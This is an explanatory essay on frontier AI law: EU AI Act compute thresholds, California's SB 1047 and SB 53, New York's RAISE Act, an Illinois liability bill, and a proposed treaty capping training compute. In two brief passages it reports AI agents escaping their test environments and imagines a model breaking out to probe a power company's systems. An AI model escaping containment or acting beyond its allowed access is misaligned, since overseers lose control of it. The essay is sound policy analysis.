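Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches. The 3% limit is the higher one for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Since negligence is enough, a developer that did not estimate its compute could be liable for unknowingly crossing the threshold. Hiding a model gains little legally, because the systemic-risk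 duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition, not from when the Commission finds out.

The European Commission can also demand access to a model for testing, require measures to reduce risk, and request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. None of these powers expressly allows it to stop a training run.

So far the Commission has used its powers cautiously, and its AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions. The Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), or on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The requests concerned how developers were meeting their continuing duties, not whether they had counted their FLOP correctly. According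 to Mondaq, some covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models on the market, while others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

In November 2026 the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and that formal investigations were possible. A regulator can use a compute threshold to decide which companies to question, but not to find out what their models have done.

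### A worked example

For many large language models, a simple formula gives the approximate training compute:

**C ≈ 6 × P × D**

*C* is the training compute in FLOP, *P* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and *D* is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

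Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Its developer would have to notify the Commission but would have had nothing to report under the main American threshold. Meta's Llama 3 405B is close to this example. The Austrian regulator RTR puts it at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to the German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

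| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 200 billion | 7.5 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 800 billion | 30 trillion | 1.44 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware. The European Commission gives the formula C = N × L × H × U, which multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieve. Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model rents 16,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, and they average 40% of that peak. The cluster performs 6.4 × 10^18 operations per second, so the training run passes the EU threshold after about 18 days and finishes after about 65.

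The duty to notify begins when the developer knows that the training run will pass 10^25, so the notice could reach the European Commission before training starts. If the duty began only when the running total passed 10^25, the developer could use its full two weeks and notify on day 32, halfway through training.

### Models that stay inside the company

Early notice is less useful if a developer can avoid giving it by keeping the model to itself. The Act generally defines the provider of a general-purpose model as someone who develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. It is unclear whether a developer that keeps its model for internal use has placed it on the market.

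The Act also excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market or goes into service. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads this exclusion as covering training before any deployment, internal or external. That reading is hard to reconcile with a duty to notify the Commission before training. Perhaps the best solution is to apply the duty only to developers who intend to market the model, but a company could then avoid early notice by saying it has no such plan.

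Whether the EU AI Act covers a company's internal use of a finished model is a separate question from whether it covers training. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) identifies four readings of the Act that would cover internal use, along with several objections, of which the research exception is especially complicated. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies cannot assume a model they keep in-house is out of scope. It cites the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a research model that OpenAI used only internally had the broadest confirmed role, according to OpenAI.

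Until a court or the legislature settles the question, the Act is weakest in the cases where early intervention would matter most. A company can create a serious risk without selling anything, by using a dangerous model to speed up its own research.

### Does compute track danger?

The best argument for using compute as a trigger is practical. Pistillo and colleagues point out that training requires compute, that developers can estimate it beforehand, and that regulators can measure it objectively and verify it afterwards. Large training runs cost millions of dollars and usually need specialised hardware, so a high threshold spares small companies, universities and hobbyists. More compute also tends to produce more capable models, although capabilities sometimes jump unexpectedly.

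The evidence linking compute to general ability is much stronger than the evidence linking it to danger. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) notes that no finding in the technical literature showed models above 10^26 FLOP to be particularly likely to cause catastrophe. Supporters of the threshold mostly saw it as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4.

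The next important model, OpenAI's o1, did not fit that expectation. Released in September 2024, it was trained to reason at length before answering. Its advance came from reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results, and from computing power used while answering questions, known as *inference compute*. The much smaller o1-mini outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding, yet was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. Since coding ability is closely related to hacking ability, both mini models are awkward cases for a compute threshold meant to catch dangerous models.

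Inference compute is difficult to add to the total. By the same arithmetic, the 400-billion-parameter model uses about 8 × 10^16 operations to write 100,000 tokens of reasoning, roughly two billionths of its training compute. That reasoning might let the model solve a problem it would otherwise fail, but the added compute is too small to matter to a threshold designed for training. Adding up every user's inference compute wouldn't work either, because a popular model would then look more dangerous than an unpopular one with the same abilities.

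*Distillation* creates another gap. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large one, which passes on some of the large model's abilities using much less compute. Under the guidelines, the student's total need not include the compute used to train the large model. Suppose our large model generates one trillion tokens of private training data for a student with 40 billion parameters, which trains on 15 trillion tokens in total. Training the student takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and generating the data, which does count, adds 0.8 × 10^24. The total of 4.4 × 10^24 is less than half the EU threshold. The European Commission might still apply the rules to the student if the same company made both models, because it treats a provider's later development of a model as part of that model's life. It could also designate the student based on its capabilities.

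A fixed threshold also weakens as training methods improve. If, for illustration, the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP today would take 0.9 × 10^25 in two years, just under the European threshold.

How to count training compute is also disputed. When lawmakers first proposed compute thresholds, the standard view was that about 99% of training compute went into pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put the share of later stages at 10 to 20% and expected it to grow. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count failed runs, the generation of artificial training data, or learning that continues after release. They also raise a harder case, in which a model above the threshold discovers a better design and the developer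 uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. They worry that American states would answer such questions differently, and that companies would adjust their methods to stay below the threshold.

The Commission answered some of these questions eleven days after their paper appeared. Developers must count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data they later discard, but not the compute used for evaluations, exploratory research or discarded experiments on generating data. This shows that regulators can write workable counting rules, but the resulting number may not remain a good guide to danger. The Commission itself calls compute an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities.

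A threshold can also become too broad. More and more ordinary models will exceed 10^25 FLOP, while "high-impact capabilities" will still mean those of the most advanced models. Developers of middling models would then have increasingly good grounds for rebuttal, and the Commission would have to spend time reviewing their arguments. The Act requires the Commission to revise the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but it would face the same difficult questions when choosing a new number.

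### A filter for further scrutiny

Pistillo and colleagues accept many of these limitations. They conclude that a compute threshold should be "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and should come with a way to update it. On this view, the threshold identifies which models to test, and the tests establish whether those models are dangerous.

Compute thresholds seem better suited to selecting models for scrutiny than to defining crimes. A developer whose harmless model is caught by a filter has to file a notice and carry out some evaluations, which is a tolerable burden, but if the same threshold defined a crime, the developer could go to prison. Updating the threshold would also require more care in criminal law, because people need to know in advance what will make them criminals. Some later proposals nevertheless give compute a larger role. Draft treaties of 2025 would use it to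 cap what anyone may train, and a bill in Congress uses the existing 10^25 threshold.

Compute could still serve as evidence. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that in a civil claim for damages, a court might treat it as one sign that harm was foreseeable. A prosecutor trying to prove recklessness could use a developer's own notice to show that it knew its model was probably among the most advanced. But the notice would be only a small part of the case, because a developer can know that its model is advanced without knowing that it creates a substantial risk of death.

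### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose changing the trigger for frontier AI rules to a company's annual spending on AI research and development, or on computing power. Companies that spend more than a certain amount would have duties covering their activities as a whole. Regulators of banks and insurers already work in much this way, partly because risky products in those industries change faster than the rules can.

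The authors expect this to affect few companies, since they count only five to ten American firms at the frontier, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on its systems. They leave open how strict the duties should be, and they do not claim that regulating developers should replace every rule about models or uses.

A trigger based on the company works much better in the problem cases above. A large developer would remain covered if it distilled a small model, relied on inference compute or found a more efficient algorithm. It would also remain covered if it never released its most dangerous model, provided the statute did not reintroduce a requirement to sell something. The duties could extend to risks that no measure of a model captures, such as theft of research secrets or an employee sabotaging a safety system.

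A spending threshold might miss a small company that obtains a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by distilling a larger one or modifying published weights. A rule based on the model's capabilities could still apply. Companies could also try to stay under the threshold by dividing their spending among subsidiaries, although tax and competition authorities have long experience with that tactic.

A spending threshold is more useful for a regulatory offence than for a serious crime. It can determine who must keep records, test models, protect weights and admit inspectors, and the law can punish a company that deliberately fails to comply. But spending a great deal on AI research is not wrongful in itself, so a legislature that wanted to imprison people for acquiring a dangerous capability would still have to define the capability.

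## California's dispute over enforcement before harm, and the state laws that followed

A compute threshold can decide who is subject to a prohibition as well as who must report. California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have used one in that way. The bill changed many times over the following months, and much of the argument was about what the state could do to a developer that had not yet hurt anyone. The Legislature passed the bill in August, and the governor vetoed it.

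### A ban on starting to train

The strictest rule in the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) applied before there was a model to examine. The bill's 16 April text required developers to "refrain from initiating training of a covered model if there remains an unreasonable risk" that someone, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

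The bill prohibited developers from starting a training run if the model was large enough to be covered and the risk was unreasonable. The Attorney General, who would enforce it, would not have to prove that the developer intended harm or even recognized the risk.

Until June, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that could be expected to perform as well as a 10^26 model would have in 2024. The second test was meant to keep covering developers who reached the same performance with less compute as algorithms improved. The June text dropped that test and added a requirement that the training compute cost more than $100 million. This made it much easier for a company to tell whether it was covered, but removed the only part of the definition based on ability.

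A developer could exempt itself from most of the duties by claiming a "limited duty exemption". Before training, it had to conclude that the planned model would be no more capable than one that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, and certify this under penalty of perjury. If it was wrong in good faith, it had to report the mistake within 30 days after training ended and stop operating the model until it complied with the other duties.

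The only crime involved was perjury, so an executive could have gone to prison for lying on a certificate, but not for training a dangerous model they had described honestly. For breaches of the duties themselves, the April text set a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and up to 30% for later breaches. For a model that cost $200 million to develop, excluding labour, the maximum would have been $20 million for the first breach and $60 million for each later one. These penalties did not require any harm to have occurred, but a court could order a model deleted only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

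An earlier draft required the Attorney General to sue if there was reasonable cause to believe that someone was breaking the law. The April amendments made suing optional by changing "shall" to "may".

The training ban was soon dropped. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the 18 June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, proposed amendments that deleted the ban and the exemption. Developers would instead have to take "other reasonable measures" to prevent unreasonable risks, and could not put a model to commercial or public use if an unreasonable risk remained. The committee called this remaining prohibition the bare minimum that Californians should expect. It stressed that the bill created no licensing regime and did not ban AI above a compute threshold.

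This was probably the most important change to the bill, although public argument later focused on penalties. The amended rule was easier to obey because a developer can test a model before releasing it but not before training it. However, it no longer prohibited anyone from acquiring a dangerous capability.

### Anthropic's case against acting first

The 3 July text of the California Legislature's *SB1047* still allowed fines when no harm had occurred. A developer that breached any of its safety duties from 2026 onwards could be fined up to 10% of the market price of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for a later breach.

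Anthropic (2024), which makes the Claude models, objected to this in a letter of 23 July. It said that it took catastrophic risks seriously and that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage them. But it opposed "broad pre-harm enforcement", meaning the state's power to sue for large penalties because a safety plan fell short of official standards. It wrote that the bill should instead "focus on holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes".

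The main reason was that too little was known about which precautions work. Anthropic had spent months drafting its own safety policy, the first in the industry, and still found many ambiguities when it applied the policy to a product launch. A new state agency with no experience of building models was unlikely to do better. Anthropic saw a substantial risk that the state would misjudge which precautions work and lock companies into bad ones, and it thought the field needed "iteration and experimentation, not prescriptive enforcement".

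Under Anthropic's alternative, a developer would have to publish a safety and security protocol but could decide what went into it. If a defect in the protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if a terrorist or other third party was also to blame. Anthropic contrasted AI models, which can in principle learn to refuse to help plan an attack, with laptops, whose makers have no realistic way to prevent attacks planned on them.

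The letter still allowed some enforcement before harm. The state could act if a company failed to write, publish or implement a protocol, if it made materially false statements about one, or if there was an imminent, catastrophic risk to the public. The state could not sue a company for having a poor protocol.

Wiener's side accepted much of this. According to The Nation (2024), he was positive about most of the proposals but reluctant to give up pre-harm enforcement entirely. Supporters had an obvious reason to want to keep it, since Anthropic itself warned of mass-casualty attacks, and a lawsuit after such an attack would come too late for the people killed.

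Anthropic also argued that its approach should appeal to honest sceptics, because they could decline to guard against risks they did not believe in, "at their own peril". This is the weakest part of the letter, because a catastrophe would mostly endanger people other than the sceptics.

### What the August amendments changed

On 15 August the Assembly's appropriations committee approved the bill with amendments, and the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Wiener said they took Anthropic's concerns into account. Nathan Calvin described the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Developers would face civil penalties only for breaches that caused harm or an imminent risk. The amendments removed the penalty of perjury, so the bill created no new criminal liability, and they also removed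 the Frontier Model Division, the proposed new regulator. They replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence cases.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) restricted the penalties but lifted the express restriction on injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it. Under the July version, a court could fine a developer that had harmed nobody but could not order it to shut a model down. The final version reversed this, so most accounts are only half right to treat the change as the end of enforcement before harm.

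| Text of SB 1047 | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Fine on a developer without harm or imminent danger? | Injunction without harm or imminent danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Starting training; release | Yes, up to 10% of development cost, then 30% | No |
| July 2024 | Commercial or public use | Yes, up to 10% of compute cost, then 30% | No |
| As passed, August 2024 | Release, and any use beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance | No | No express bar, but the general law on injunctions applies |

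Calvin described the new wording on injunctions as a simplification that brought the bill closer to existing California law, under which a court grants an injunction only if a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury. He thought this made the bar "high but reachable". But in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic pointed out that the Attorney General could still seek to enforce the entire bill by injunction before any harm had occurred, and called this "a vector for overreach". It was also uneasy about compulsory audits, because auditors would have to judge something as open-ended as reasonable care. Still, it now believed that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain.

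The final version also extended the prohibition beyond the commercial and public use covered by the July text. It applied to any use not exclusively related to training the model, evaluating it or complying with the law, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. California's rule would therefore have covered a company that kept a dangerous model for its own research, a case where it is unclear how the EU's AI Act applies.

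The developer in the earlier example has a model on its own servers that can carry out serious cyberattacks. Under the April text, starting the training run might itself have been a breach, and the state could have sought a fine. Under the final text, the company could have trained and tested the model lawfully if it had taken the required precautions. If it then used the model for internal projects despite an unreasonable risk, the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop it. The state could have fined the company only if the breach was also an imminent threat to public safety, a phrase the bill left undefined. A model that had broken out of its test environment and was probing a power company's systems might qualify, but merely being capable of this probably wouldn't be enough.

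After the amendments, operators of large computing clusters could be fined even if no one was harmed, for failing to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The fine was up to $50,000, or $100,000 for a later breach. Oddly, a developer that trained such a model with no safety protocol could be fined only if harm or imminent danger followed.

### The veto

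The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate agreed by 30 to 9, according to LegiPlex. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action" (Office of the Governor of California, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). He wanted proactive guardrails and severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors. He objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. He also objected to its focus on the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

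The Governor's reason for the veto was a strange one to apply to SB 1047. The bill would have required the Government Operations Agency, an existing state body, to update the compute threshold every year from 2027, and its central duties depended on the risk a covered model posed. The veto settled very little about when the state should step in, since the Governor and the bill's author said they agreed on that.

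### Why liability after the event may not be enough

Economists had been arguing about this for decades. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compared two ways of making people take care: letting victims sue after an accident, and setting safety rules beforehand. Shavell argued that liability works better when companies know more about the risks than the regulator does. It is also cheaper to run, because courts become involved only when something goes wrong. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when it would probably escape a lawsuit, for example because nobody could trace the harm to it.

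Anthropic's letter relies on the first of these points. Supporters of the bill were, in effect, relying on the inability to pay.

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage. A $1 billion precaution would remove the risk.

- The expected harm to society is 1% of $500 billion, or **$5 billion**. Spending $1 billion to avoid it is an excellent bargain.
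- The developer cannot lose more than it has. Its expected liability is 1% of $50 billion, or **$0.5 billion**, so it would spend $1 billion to save half that amount.

A developer that cares only about money will release the model without the precaution, even if the courts work perfectly and award the victims their full losses. For it to take the precaution, the developer would have to be worth at least $100 billion, or the chance of disaster would have to rise to 2%.

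If the chance of disaster is *p* and the harm would be *H*, a precaution is worthwhile for society whenever it costs less than *p* × *H*. A developer with assets *A* will pay for it only if it costs less than *p* × *A*. The developer therefore won't buy precautions that cost between these two amounts, and that range widens as the possible harm grows.

The example is simplified. Some developers belong to companies worth trillions of dollars, which could pay $500 billion. Executives also care about their reputations and presumably want to avoid causing deaths. But many precautions require delay, and a company in a close race may well persuade itself that a 1% risk is only 0.1%.

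SB 1047's fines would not have changed the developer's decision if training the model took $1 billion of computing power. Under the July text, the fine for a first breach could not exceed $100 million. Even if the state was certain to discover the missing precaution and a court imposed the maximum fine, leaving the precaution out would cost the developer an expected $0.6 billion, still well short of $1 billion. The higher rate for a later breach would raise that figure to $0.8 billion. The August version would not have added any deterrence in this case, because the penalty would have come after the disaster, when the company was already bankrupt.

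An order not to release the model is much more powerful than a fine, because the developer earns nothing from the model until it takes the precaution. On these figures, both sides put too much weight on fines and too little on the power to seek an injunction. But Anthropic's objection about knowledge still applies, because an official who can't tell which precaution works might order the wrong one or stop a model that was safe.

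Liability and regulation each cover some of the other's weaknesses when regulators know too little about the risks and companies can't pay for all the harm they might cause, so Shavell did not conclude that one should always replace the other. SB 1047 as passed combined the two, since a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its safety protocol and how that protocol compared with competitors' protocols.

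### Weil's proposal: make small accidents expensive

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed a way to fix liability without leaving the decision to a regulator. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should award punitive damages, which go beyond what the victim lost, when an AI system causes a modest harm in a way that could have led to an uninsurable catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the larger risk it took while it still has the money.

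Suppose the failure in the example also carries a 10% chance of a lesser accident costing $100 million, and the same precaution would prevent both. The developer would never pay for $4.5 billion of the expected harm ($5 billion minus $0.5 billion). To recover that amount through an accident with a 10% chance of happening, a court would have to award $45 billion in punitive damages. The developer would then face the full social cost of its decision and would buy the precaution. Punitive damages of about $4.9 billion would be enough to make the precaution worth buying, but even that is 49 times the victim's loss.

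Weil's proposal to use punitive damages faces a constitutional difficulty. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards will be valid if they are ten or more times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. Juries may take some account of harm that a defendant might have caused, but Weil's scheme depends on potential harm to millions of strangers. American courts also generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so the law would have to change for his proposal to reach a developer that was merely careless.

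A more basic objection is that the damages depend on a small accident happening first. If a dangerous model behaves well until it causes a disaster, no court can award them beforehand. A jury would also have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, and billions of dollars could depend on whether it chose, say, 1% or 0.01%. Regulators face the same uncertainty, but they can at least ask for more tests.

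Weil also suggests requiring developers to carry liability insurance. This would take effect before any harm, because an insurer could refuse cover or insist on precautions. It would bring back a gatekeeper, though a private one with money at stake. However, insurance can't cover losses larger than the industry can pay, and punitive damages are meant to address those losses.

### SB 53 punishes broken promises

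Wiener tried again in 2025 with *SB 53*, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Newsom signed it, and its main duties took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026).

The law keeps the 10^26 threshold but applies its heaviest duties to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Late amendments raised that figure from $100 million, according to a September 2025 analysis in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. The same amendments removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The revenue test does not cover a wealthy laboratory with no sales, which a spending test of the kind Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer would have covered.

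A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. Under the California Legislature's *California § 22757.15* (2025), it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it:

- fails to publish or send a required document
- makes a false or misleading statement of a kind that the law prohibits
- fails to report a safety incident
- fails to follow its own framework.

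Only the Attorney General can sue. None of these breaches requires that anyone was harmed, and the penalty provision mentions no mental element, although the amount depends on how severe the violation is. Developers have 15 days to report most incidents, but only 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to a California Legislature analysis.

California can now enforce AI safety rules before harm occurs, and in one respect its power is broader than it would have been under SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. The final version of SB 1047 would have let the state fine a developer for ignoring its own safety protocol only if harm or imminent danger resulted. SB 53 allows a fine without either. However, SB 53 does not prohibit releasing or using a model when doing so poses an unreasonable risk, and it gives the state no express power to stop a model's release or use.

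SB 53 is close to what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024, and Anthropic (2025) endorsed it before it passed, citing lessons from SB 1047. But in its August 2024 letter to Newsom, the company warned that transparency alone could let companies declare very weak safety practices and face only public disapproval. It considered "harder incentives", such as stronger liability for catastrophes, essential. SB 53 requires transparency but includes little of these stronger incentives.

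The duty to follow one's own framework also gives developers a reason to promise less. A developer that promises to pause training when a model reaches a certain level of hacking ability can be fined if it carries on. A competitor that promised only to "consider appropriate measures" faces much less risk of a fine. The fines are too small to offset this effect. In the worked example, the developer would have needed another $0.5 billion of incentive to take the precaution, which is equal to 500 maximum penalties.

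### New York drops its ban

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stronger than the final law. It prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined large developers as those that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, and critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. The penalty was up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, whether or not the harm occurred.

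Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban on deployment. The amended Act largely follows SB 53, with the same 10^26 compute threshold and $500 million revenue test. Before any harm occurs, the state can punish a large developer for failing to make required reports or for making false statements. The maximum penalty is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, which is stricter than California's rule. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

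Both states dropped the duty not to release a dangerous model but kept the duties to write, publish and report. That choice is defensible, because whether a company published a document is a question of fact, while reasonable experts may disagree about whether a risk is unreasonable. But a developer in either state can now release a model it has publicly called dangerous and still comply fully with the state's frontier AI law.

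### An Illinois bill that would protect developers

An Illinois bill would instead use safety protocols to protect developers from liability. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), in February 2026. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for critical harms caused by a frontier model if the developer did not cause them intentionally or recklessly, published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and followed the protocol before release. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations or at a compute cost above $100 million.

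Under SB 1047, a court would have weighed the quality of a developer's protocol in deciding whether the developer was at fault. SB 3444 requires the protocol to cover a list of subjects, including testing, risk thresholds and cybersecurity, but sets no standard for how good any of it must be. A developer could publish a mediocre protocol, follow it, and owe nothing to the victims of a disaster that a careful company would have prevented.

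In Shavell's terms, the bill weakens liability without replacing it with regulation that can be enforced before harm. It makes a false certification to the Attorney General a violation, but the text as introduced sets no penalty for one and does not let the state stop a release. A developer can also qualify by agreeing to be bound by European safety requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. Those routes might bring real outside scrutiny, but they are optional.

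The immunity applies only to critical harm, defined as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in property damage. Oddly, this means a careless developer could face lawsuits from all the families if its model killed 99 people, but might owe nothing if it killed 100.

One argument for some protection is that a developer that cannot predict its liability may be unable to buy insurance, and might move elsewhere or abandon a useful product. The bill also preserves liability for recklessness, so it would probably not protect the developer in the worked example, which knew of a 1% chance of a $500 billion disaster and saved money by ignoring it. The immunity would help a company more if it had never estimated the risk, which rewards developers for not investigating risks. The subjective test of recklessness already has this problem, and under the bill it would apply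 to the largest disasters.

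## Proposals to outlaw the precursors of superintelligence, 2025

While California and New York were dropping their bans on releasing dangerous models, researchers and campaigners were proposing to forbid much earlier steps. They wanted governments to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, if necessary by limiting how much computing power a company could use and what its researchers could study. None of these proposals is law, but their drafters had to decide where to draw the line between lawful and unlawful steps toward a system that nobody has yet built.

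### Why a ban cannot simply name extinction

*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* argued that a ban on any AI that could lead to human extinction would operate too late. The word "could" would let a court act earlier, but the court would then have to decide whether a particular model was capable of ending humanity, when experts openly disagree and there is no past case for comparison. The developer would face the same difficulty before starting training.

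The lawyer would ban the precursors instead, mainly by analogy with nuclear arms control. Arms control relies on measurable limits rather than a ban on "weapons that might end humanity". Examples include tests with zero yield, 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The plutonium and missile figures don't mark the point at which a crime begins, though. The first helps inspectors judge how much missing material should alarm them, and the second comes from an export-control arrangement.

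Two other analogies come from commercial law. In Europe, a manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it took every possible care, but this is a poor analogy because nobody can claim until the product has caused damage. Export control is closer. Supplying restricted software without a licence breaches US export controls whatever the supplier intended, although only wilful breaches carry criminal penalties.

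For AI, the lawyer suggests banning abilities such as autonomous replication, acquiring resources at scale and systematic deception, but only as examples. So the essay argues well for precise thresholds but does not propose one.

In the comments, one reader pointed out that most serious proposals already use limits on compute or chips, and the lawyer conceded that the original claim was too broad. Another said that a campaign slogan need not be a statute, since the American assault weapons ban had a simple name but a detailed list of forbidden features. A third used the same ban to argue that a clear threshold can still measure the wrong thing, because much of the list concerned how a gun looked, and powerful hunting rifles stayed legal.

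Another proposal was to ban all AI systems except those verifiably incapable of becoming dangerous, such as those trained only on protein structures. One critic replied that, by the same reasoning, a glass of tap water would count as a nuclear weapon until its owner proved otherwise. The comparison is a little unfair, because physicists understand tap water far better than anyone understands large AI models, but it shows how much depends on who bears the burden of proof.

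### Moving abroad

A commenter working in Tokyo questioned whether the line has to be precise. Japan's tax authority, he said, uses deliberately ambiguous rules and acts against companies that obey the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. It publishes answers to companies' questions but doesn't consider itself bound by them if a company exploits a loophole in bad faith. An AI authority could do the same.

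The lawyer worried that companies would respond by moving their most dangerous projects to countries with looser rules. The commenter answered that any global treaty would need the power to catch this. Ambiguity may work for an authority that collects taxes or refuses licences, but it works much less well in a criminal court, because nobody should go to prison for relying on official advice that the authority later disowned.

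Companies can relocate to avoid precise rules too. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, argues that a company can generally escape a local ban on a technology by moving, so governments must agree on the most important prohibitions internationally. A country can punish its own citizens for what they do abroad, as the United States does with atomic weapons, but this doesn't stop foreign competitors.

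Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They thought the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years if both countries paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere.

### An agreement built on limits

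Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation best known for arguing that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Their draft, published in November 2025, defines superintelligence as AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This is very close to the definition that the lawyer criticised. The agreement avoids the problem by making other things unlawful, mainly training runs above certain sizes:

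- **Below 10^22 FLOP**, anyone may train a model without telling the authorities.
- **Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP**, the developer must hand over its code and give supervised access to its data before it starts. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an official list.
- **Above 10^24 FLOP**, training is forbidden.
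- **For models that already exist**, further training above 10^23 FLOP is forbidden.

The ban starts at a tenth of the training compute at which the EU merely presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. The smallest model in the earlier table of training runs used 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold, but training it would break this agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that companies had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025.

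Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. At half their peak speed in a low-precision format, they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. They would reach the monitoring threshold for training, 10^22 FLOP, in about a week, but would need two years to reach the prohibited level, 10^24 FLOP. Somebody with 16 undeclared chips could therefore cross the first threshold in secret, but would find it impractical to reach the second.

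Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would update the register every 90 days. Inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work to check what the chips were doing. Slow cables between chips would also hinder training, which with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model does.

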